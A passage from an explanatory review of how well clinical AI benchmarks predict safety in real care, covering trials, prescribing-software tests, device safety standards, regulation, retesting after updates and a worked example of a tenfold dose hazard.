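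The conclusion may be right, but the size of the gap is weak evidence for it. The scores come from different models and measure different things. HealthBench's 60% is the share of rubric points earned, while MedAgentBench's 70% is the share of tasks completed. The lowest figure, 46%, comes from DiagnosisArena, a set of difficult published cases on which practising physicians averaged 20%. The review bases its 40% to 50% figure for safety on CSEDB alone, but elsewhere gives CSEDB's average as 54.7%. Gong and colleagues have low certainty in comparisons between benchmarks.

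A difference in averages also doesn't show how well exam scores predict performance in the clinic. If every system scored exactly 30 points lower in the clinic than on the exam, the exam would greatly overstate performance but would still rank the systems perfectly.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) provides a better comparison because it tested the same ten models at three levels. They scored 0.975 to 0.997 on guideline knowledge, 0.292 to 0.658 on standardised clinical scenarios and 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios, and their rankings changed between levels. The guideline scores span only about 0.02, which makes it hard to tell good models from bad ones. In the laboratory scenarios, the models averaged 0.770 for picking out the clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations.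 The materials were all in Chinese, and even the hardest level was a benchmark test in which the models' answers affected no patients.

### The system tested and the system deployed

A prediction can also fail because the hospital uses a different system from the one tested. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on an experiment led by Mount Sinai and published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models instructions that could conflict with a patient's safety and had them choose between safe and potentially harmful actions. Adding a short reminder to verify or escalate such requests cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

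Based on this experiment, if a developer publishes a score measured with the reminder and a hospital installs the model without it, the rate of harmful responses would be about 1.6 times the published rate. Testing without the reminder and installing the model with it would make the product look worse than it is. The models' answers also varied between runs, although 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs gave the same category of response every time.

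The two rates are not estimates of risk in hospitals, as the study makes clear. Of the 601 cases, 501 were synthetic variants of 50 templates, and the other 100 came from a database of hospital records. The more than 10 million outputs make the averages precise for these cases, but not more representative of daily work on a ward.

The BenchmarkCards that Raman and colleagues propose are a way to expose such mismatches before anyone relies on a score. The benchmark's builder fills in one side of the card once, and each prospective user fills in the other. Their example uses the Oxford trial, with the models' solo test as the benchmark. In shortened form, it looks like this:

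| Question | The benchmark | A chatbot for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the questions? | Experienced physicians | Patients write their own |
| Do they contain all the information needed? | Yes | Patients may omit or misreport facts |
| One message or a conversation? | One message | A conversation |
| Who makes the final decision? | The model | The patient |
| What does the score measure? | Whether the model was right | The result depends on what the patient does |

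The first three rows are assumptions about the task, and the last two are assumptions about outcomes. Raman and colleagues suggest testing the outcome assumptions only after checking the task assumptions, which takes fewer resources. The example has no row for prompts, tools and safeguards, but the Mount Sinai result is a reason to add one. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions.

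### Errors and outcomes in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Penda Health uses it in its clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a year's internship provide most of the care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The research team included staff from Penda and OpenAI, and the tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

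Independent physicians reviewed visit documentation and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. When GPT-4.1 did the rating, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so relying on the model's ratings would have overstated the reduction in treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

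*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes directly. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 facilities between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Michigan Public (2026) reports that this version of the tool also used GPT-4o. Experts judged the main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without, according to ReachMD, although documentation and treatment planning improved. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, describes the tool as safe but says it had no significant effect on short-term outcomes.

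The trial leaves open the possibility that fewer errors make a difference to patients. If the two groups were about equal in size, the results are compatible with a treatment failure rate anywhere from 0.4 points lower to 0.8 points higher, and allowing for the grouping of patients by clinician would widen that range. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and a missed chronic disease may cause no problems for years. Still, the result means a benchmark could predict physicians' ratings of errors without predicting treatment failure within two weeks.

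Raman and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues. Health workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses after seeing a language model's feedback and preferred the notes made with its help. But they got no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

These studies don't establish whether a benchmark score predicts results in care. Each AI Consult study evaluated only one tool, and measuring a correlation requires several. The Oxford trial has results for both the models alone and people using them, but the overall figures of 95% and 34% show only that performance fell, not whether the models with better scores helped people more. NOHARM's physician trial used the benchmark's own scoring, so it has no independent measure to compare the scores with.

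### Benchmarks as a first screen

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this evidence. Raman and colleagues consider benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes even multiple-choice tests as a useful early signal. Alaa and colleagues note that most researchers can't install a model in a hospital. Trials are also slow. The randomised trial of AI Consult took almost three months to enrol its patients and appeared about a year later, by which time OpenAI had released several newer models. A developer can run a benchmark on each new version in a day, without harming patients if the model fails.

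Failing a benchmark can be more informative than passing it. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to a user who has clearly said she takes warfarin, it will probably make the same mistake when she mentions warfarin halfway through a long message. But a chatbot may get the clear case right and still miss the harder one.

A screen can also reject good systems. If a hospital had used MedQA to shortlist the top three of the seven models in Alaa and colleagues' study, it would have excluded Llama 3 and Chimera Llama, the two that did best on patient notes like its own. Rejecting only the lowest scorer, Orpomed, would have worked, since it came last on both MedQA and the notes. A builder who proposes a pass mark therefore needs some evidence about the systems that score just below it.

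### What a predictive study would need

The first requirement is enough systems. If a study finds a correlation of 0.6 between benchmark scores and results in care, the 95% confidence interval depends on how many systems it compared:

| Systems | Approximate interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

No hospital will let 20 systems advise its patients, but a hospital could run all 20 silently on current records and have clinicians review the outputs. It could then randomly assign real users to the few systems that seem safe enough. Versions of one model with different prompts and safeguards can count as separate systems, though they add less information than unrelated ones.

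Each system also needs enough cases in the second measurement. Suppose one chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of real conversations and another in 2%, and clinicians review 300 conversations from each. The worse chatbot will look as good as the better one, or better, about one time in five. Noise of this kind makes a benchmark seem less predictive than it is:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the outside measure)

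Reliability here is the correlation between two repeated measurements of the same systems. If the true correlation were 0.8 and the reliabilities of the two measures were 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation would be only about 0.54.

Researchers should test each system exactly as it will run in care and publish the benchmark scores before collecting the results from real use. Reviewers of those results shouldn't know the scores, and they should look for the same harms the benchmark covers, including omissions. Researchers should also record what users did with the advice, so that they can distinguish bad advice from good advice that nobody followed.

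Newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any benchmark might correlate with performance in real care if a study includes models from several years. A safety benchmark should predict that performance better than a model's release date or exam score. It also has to do so among the recent systems a hospital would consider, whose scores may differ by only a few points.

A hospital choosing between two products only needs the benchmark to rank them correctly, but a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 200 replies could put someone in hospital" requires an accurate estimate of the rate. To support such a claim, the researchers would have to use the benchmark to forecast each system's rate of unsafe replies in real conversations, then compare the forecasts with the rates reviewers find, preferably at a second hospital whose data wasn't used to make the forecasts.

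## How benchmarks fit with existing clinical quality assurance

A study that could show whether a benchmark predicts harm would take years, and hospitals have to choose AI products sooner than that. They already face this problem with blood tests, infusion pumps and prescribing software. For these they combine several checks, none of which would be enough alone.

### Laboratory tests

Before a laboratory reports results from a new method, it validates the method. Staff measure samples whose values they know from a trusted method, repeat the measurements to see how much they vary, and look for substances that interfere. When a US laboratory buys a test that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already cleared, it does a smaller validation, confirming the maker's accuracy and precision figures with its own staff and equipment and checking that the normal range suits its patients. A hospital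 could treat a vendor's benchmark result the same way, by repeating some of the cases on the version of the system it has installed and adding cases from its own records.

The laboratory then runs controls, usually every day. A control is a sample with a known value, such as a potassium level of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs. Staff choose how far a control can stray before they stop reporting results. With two controls a day and normal random variation, a limit of two standard deviations causes a false alarm about one day in 11. A limit of three does so about one day in 185, but small drifts take longer to detect. Many laboratories treat two standard deviations as a warning and stop reporting at three.

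An AI system can have controls too. Suppose a hospital runs the same 200 cases every week and usually finds about six unsafe answers, with a standard deviation of two. Finding 13 one week is a reason to check what changed, such as a model update that the vendor didn't mention. A steady count shows only that the system is behaving as before, which could include making the same dangerous mistake every week.

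An outside body also sends samples to the laboratory without revealing their values. For most common tests in the US, five samples arrive three times a year, and the laboratory must get at least four of the five right. Staff know which samples these are and could measure them with extra care, so federal rules require them to handle the samples as they would a patient's and forbid sending them to another laboratory. A benchmark could similarly forbid special prompts or extra attempts that real users wouldn't get.

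The processed samples used in laboratory proficiency testing sometimes behave differently from fresh blood. Organisers therefore often compare each laboratory with others that use the same instrument, which is fairer but hides any error that all those instruments share. Benchmarks that take their reference answers from language models can similarly miss errors that those models share with the model being tested.

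### Test orders in prescribing software

The existing test most similar to a clinical AI benchmark is one for prescribing software, run since 2008 by the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit organisation that rates hospitals. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A hospital enters invented patients into its live record system, with their diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician orders drugs for them and notes which orders trigger a warning or a block. Almost all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died, unlike the random inputs that *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* treats as current practice.

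The score is the share of dangerous orders that set off the right warning, leaving out drugs that the hospital can't prescribe. The test also includes harmless orders as controls, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on these or take longer than six hours to finish. Fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified each year.

Leapfrog Group (2010) reported that the software at 214 hospitals missed half of the routine errors in the test and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Nearly all the hospitals did better after they adjusted their systems and ran the test again. Classen and colleagues found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. By then hospitals caught 98.4% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33.2% of orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis.

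The share of hospitals that meet Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025 (Leapfrog Group, 2026). But the standard is lenient. A hospital must enter at least 85% of its inpatient medication orders by computer and get warnings on at least 60% of the test errors (Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026), so it can pass even if its software misses four in ten serious test errors.

The evidence that these scores track real harm comes largely from one 2013 study. Classen and colleagues cite its finding that hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in score. But the study covered only 1,000 admissions at five hospitals, and it found no clear relationship when it also counted errors that could have caused harm but didn't. The figure also can't hold over the whole range of scores. The study put the reduction at 43%, which implies a starting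 rate of about ten injuries per 100 admissions, so three such increases would prevent more injuries than occurred. Even so, few AI benchmarks have been compared with patient injuries at all.

### One product in 358 hospitals

Many hospitals buy the drug knowledge behind their warnings from a separate company. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, gave the Leapfrog test to one such product, Medi-Span, with every alert switched on and before anyone had installed it in a record system. They compared the result with the scores of hospitals that used the product:

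| Type of dangerous order | Product with all alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose too high | 100% | 80.6% |
| Interaction with another drug | 100% | 78.0% |
| Unsuitable for the diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22.0% |
| Wrong route, such as injecting an oral drug | 50% | 95.3% |
| **Overall** | **94%** | **65.7%** |

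Hospitals' overall scores ranged from 24.2% to 100% in 2018. Across 358 hospitals from 2017 to 2019, the make of the record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation. Co and colleagues conclude that how hospitals configure the system matters far more.

Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes Medi-Span, and this conclusion puts the responsibility on the company's customers. The 94% is also a poor target because clinicians who see every possible alert learn to dismiss them. The test hardly measures this problem, since it uses false alarms only to disqualify hospitals. Still, hospitals with the same product differed enormously, and a test of the product alone could not have revealed that.

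Benchmark builders could copy several features of the Leapfrog test. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes cheating harder. Leapfrog dropped the allergy orders once nearly every hospital caught them, and it updates the scenarios when clinical guidelines change. Most importantly, the test runs on the system clinicians use.

### Audit, incident reports and case review

In a clinical audit, staff choose a standard, such as giving antibiotics within an hour of recognising septic shock, and check records to see how often care met it. They then change something and audit again. A benchmark usually covers only the measurement, so someone has to act on the result and repeat the test.

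Incident reports are a good source of new test cases, but they do not reliably show how often incidents occur. If reports about an AI product double in a month, the product may have become more dangerous, or the hospital may have made the reporting form easier to fill in. Case review reconstructs how a single bad outcome happened and often finds several causes. Because reviewers know the outcome, a warning sign that was hard to spot at the time can look obvious to them.

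*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on clinical audit tasks. Clinicians wrote 25 audit questions, and the researchers applied each to 30 real patients from a public set of hospital records, giving 750 cases. The agent has to find the evidence in the patient's record, look up the relevant policy and give one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

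One question asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The evidence is creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The rules work like this:

- The verdict is "yes" if any creatinine level after the scan is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline.
- It is "no" if there are at least two measurements after the scan and neither shows such a rise.
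- With only one normal measurement, there is not enough data, because the level may have peaked later.
- For a patient on long-term dialysis the question is medically ambiguous, since creatinine no longer reflects how the kidneys are working.

The 16 systems tested got 65.3% to 76.1% of the verdicts right. All of them gave a definite answer in undecidable cases more often than they withheld one in decidable cases. In an audit, a system that makes this error could report that no injury occurred when the blood test needed to detect one was missing.

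Chatrath and colleagues also scored how each agent reached its verdict. Clinicians listed forbidden shortcuts for every question, such as treating the time a scan was ordered as the time it took place. When correct verdicts counted only if the agent had taken no forbidden shortcut, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the agents' ranking changed. Human auditors have the same reason to care about method, because a shortcut that gives the right answer for one patient may give the wrong answer for another.

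The reference verdicts came from three AI systems, which applied the full rules and voted. They were unanimous in 556 cases and split two to one in 183. Clinicians decided the other 11, where all three verdicts differed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of 24 majority verdicts. If a quarter of all 183 majority verdicts are wrong, that is about 46 errors, or 6% of the benchmark's reference verdicts. The best and worst systems tested are only 11 points apart, so these errors could affect the ranking. The clinicians also worked from the AI systems' reports instead of searching the records themselves, so they could easily have missed evidence that all three systems missed.

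Two of the voting models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among those tested, which may favour them. CliniCARE-Bench measures how well an AI audits care, not how safely it gives care. A hospital might use such an agent to find records worth reviewing, including those of patients whose doctors used AI, but people would still have to check a sample of the cases it clears.

### Safety standards for devices and software

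Manufacturers of medical devices follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of those devices. They define the intended use, then list the hazards and the sequence of events by which each could hurt someone. For each hazard, they estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, using scales much like those that benchmarks borrow. They reduce the risk preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding a safeguard such as an alarm, and only as a last resort by putting a warning in the manual. They then have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits, and they keep collecting information after the product goes on sale.

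In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning (ISO, 2026). It excludes devices based on large language models or generative AI. Manufacturers of those devices must still follow ISO 14971, but without equivalent guidance. For the devices it covers, ISO/TS 24971-2 adds no new requirements, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026).

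IEC 62304 covers how manufacturers develop and maintain the software in a device. They have to write down requirements, test against them, control which version is in use, and investigate problems after release. The current text dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. Johner Institute, a consultancy, reported in July 2026 that a second edition may not appear until 2029.

Under IEC 62304, manufacturers sort software into three classes by how badly a failure could hurt someone, and they must assume when doing so that the software will fail. A developer therefore can't use a low benchmark error rate to put a dosing program in a less demanding class. The standard does not cover validation or final release of the device (IEC, 2006), so following it does not show that the product works for patients.

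England has two further standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. Both groups must keep a hazard log, write a safety case that explains why the product is safe enough, and have a clinical safety officer oversee the work. Manufacturers who already follow ISO 14971 must still meet DCB0129, as NHS England explains.

The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 are from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes gaps in how they deal with AI and with monitoring after a product goes live. Health bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, and future versions will probably require full compliance under newer legal powers. A consultation on both standards closed in September 2026.

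### Regulators in the US and Europe

FDA normally reviews significant changes to an approved device, which is a poor fit for AI because developers update it so often. Final guidance issued in August 2025 explains an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes planned changes in advance, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that FDA then allows the covered updates without a new application for each one. Any other significant change still needs a new submission.

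FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices over their whole life, including after release. MedTech Dive reports that the head of FDA's device centre later said the agency planned to issue a final version. The final version is on FDA's "B-list", the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda.

In the European Union, software with a medical purpose is a medical device under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an independent body usually has to assess it before it can be sold. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for such products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until August 2028, so manufacturers need to check which date applies.

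Many clinical AI products fall outside the device rules. US law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions if the clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. FDA effectively widened this exemption in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA will no longer enforce device rules on tools that give a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

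General-purpose chatbots are the largest gap in clinical quality assurance because their developers don't sell them as medical devices. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* notes that ECRI deliberately tested ordinary chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, instead of products designed for health. When someone at home asks one of these chatbots about chest pain, no hospital has checked the installation and no clinical safety officer has signed a safety case. A public benchmark may then be the only outside evidence about safety, although it was never meant to be relied on so heavily.

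### What a benchmark can contribute to a safety case

Most of these standards ask for the same few things, and a benchmark can help with some of them.

| Duty | What a benchmark can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | Nothing, since the cases should follow from it | The manufacturer's decision about who will use the product and for what |
| List the hazards | Failures that the testers did not expect | Clinicians' experience, incident reports, a walk through the workflow |
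| Show that a safeguard works | Results on the same cases with and without it | Evidence that staff use it as intended |
| Validate locally | Cases to repeat | The hospital's own records, drug list and users |
| Monitor after release | A fixed set of cases to rerun | Reviews of real use and incident reports |
| Accept the remaining risk | An estimate of one error rate | A judgement by someone accountable for it |

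A safety case can cite a benchmark as evidence that a specific version of the product was tested for a particular hazard with a given number of cases. It shouldn't cite a bare overall score, such as "The product scored 92% on a safety benchmark", because the reader can't tell which hazards account for the other 8%. The coverage plan and the hazard log should therefore refer to each other, so that the benchmark's builder can see which hazards in the log have no test cases.

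### A tenfold dose error, from log to review

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to read doctors' notes and draft medication orders for children. One entry in its hazard log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent drafts an order for ten times the intended dose |
| Possible cause | The agent reads "1.0 mg" as "10 mg" |
| Harm | A one-year-old weighing 10 kg gets 10 mg of morphine instead of 1 mg and stops breathing |
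| Severity | Death |
| Existing safeguard | A pharmacist reviews each order |
| New safeguard | A program blocks morphine orders above 0.2 mg per kg |

The hospital tests the agent on 300 notes that contain decimal doses and finds no tenfold errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate on such notes could still be as high as 1%. If the agent drafts 20,000 orders a year from notes like these, a 1% rate would mean 200 tenfold errors a year.

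**Control.** The hospital adds the program that blocks high doses. Testers try orders just below and just above the limit, and orders for patients with no recorded weight, which the program should also block. If the program stops 95% of tenfold errors and the pharmacist catches 80% of the rest, up to two errors a year would still reach a nurse. A benchmark can't determine whether that risk is acceptable. For a dose that could kill a child, the clinical safety officer might reject it and require a doctor to type in every morphine dose by hand.

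Suppose the hospital starts using the program after further testing, and it blocks about two orders a week. If it blocked nine in one week, someone should check whether the model has changed, because the probability of that happening by chance is only about 1 in 4,000 if the errors are independent. Three weeks with no blocks should also prompt a check, since the program may have stopped working. The hospital can also adapt the laboratory's daily control by entering an order for 10 mg for an invented 10 kg child each morning and confirming that the program blocks it.

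**Incident review.** A nurse then finds a 10 mg order for a one-year-old that nobody stopped. Reviewers find that the agent had also misread the child's weight, entering "10.0 kg" as 100 kg. The program divided 10 mg by 100 kg, got 0.1 mg per kg and allowed the order. The 95% estimate assumed the weight was right, but the same kind of mistake caused both the wrong dose and the program's failure to catch it.

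The hospital adds this cause to the log, has the program compare each child's weight with their age, and searches past orders for the same error. It adds notes with decimal weights to the test set and sends the case to the vendor so that other hospitals can test for it. *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that Leapfrog's chief executive recommends a similar analysis whenever prescribing software fails to give a warning.

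### Shared outside tests or local tests

Some people want benchmarks to serve as a shared outside test, as blind samples do for laboratories. A small hospital can't assemble 29 specialists to rate thousands of recommendations, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to try. An outside body can keep its cases secret, and it has no product to sell. Results from a common test also let buyers compare products, which gives vendors a reason to improve.

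The case for local testing is that safety depends on the setting. A hospital may use different drug names, write notes in its own shorthand or treat patients whom the benchmark leaves out. The Medi-Span results are the best evidence for this view. A buyer who relied on the 94% score would have learned very little about a hospital where the same product scored 24%.

The weight each argument deserves depends on how much of the variation in safety comes from differences between installations. For prescribing software, most of the variation came from these differences, because hospitals chose which warnings to switch on. A chatbot that every customer reaches through the same website may vary much less, apart from differences among its users, while an agent connected to local records may vary as much as prescribing software. Researchers could measure this variation by running the same cases on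 one product at 20 hospitals, which would show how far one hospital can rely on another's tests.

The Leapfrog test combines the two approaches, since an outside body supplies the cases and each hospital runs them on its own system. Something similar would work for clinical agents, although hospitals would have to add cases for their own hazards. It would also need a way to deal with non-participants. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that Leapfrog no longer grades hospitals that don't take part. If a test of AI products were voluntary, the vendors that expected the worst results could choose not to enter.

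### Retesting after updates

Classen and colleagues advise hospitals to test their prescribing software at least once a year and after every upgrade. AI products need such testing more, because a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing anything users see. A hospital's contract should therefore require notice of such changes and ideally let the hospital keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

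The old and new versions of a system should be compared case by case, because the total score can stay the same while the failures change. Suppose each version fails 10 of 500 cases, but only two of those cases are the same. The new version then fails eight cases that the old one passed, and doctors who have learned the old version's weaknesses won't expect the new ones. Someone should read those eight answers. Running the old version a second time shows how many such changes occur by chance. A manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan can commit in advance to this comparison and specify which new failures would stop the release.

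### Vendors who advertise their rank

An advertised benchmark rank may describe a version of the product that no longer exists. In the October 2026 post *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*, Doximity's chief medical officer (Phull, 2026) calls the company's result on NOHARM "independent validation" of its approach, in which physicians review answers and their edits improve later ones. According to the post, the product learns from these edits continuously and its index of medical literature is updated daily. If so, the product that a hospital buys in December differs from the one that the researchers tested.

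The result also can't show that physician review explains the product's rank. That would require comparing the same product with and without the review. Phull's post names the models that the product outperformed but gives no rates of severe harm, so a reader can't tell whether the difference in performance would matter to a patient.

A hospital can ask the vendor for the missing details: the version tested, the test date, the severe-harm rate with its confidence interval, and any changes since. It can then run the published NOHARM cases on the product it is about to install. Because those cases are public, a good result could reflect training on them. But a severe error on a case that the tested version got right would be worth raising before signing the contract.
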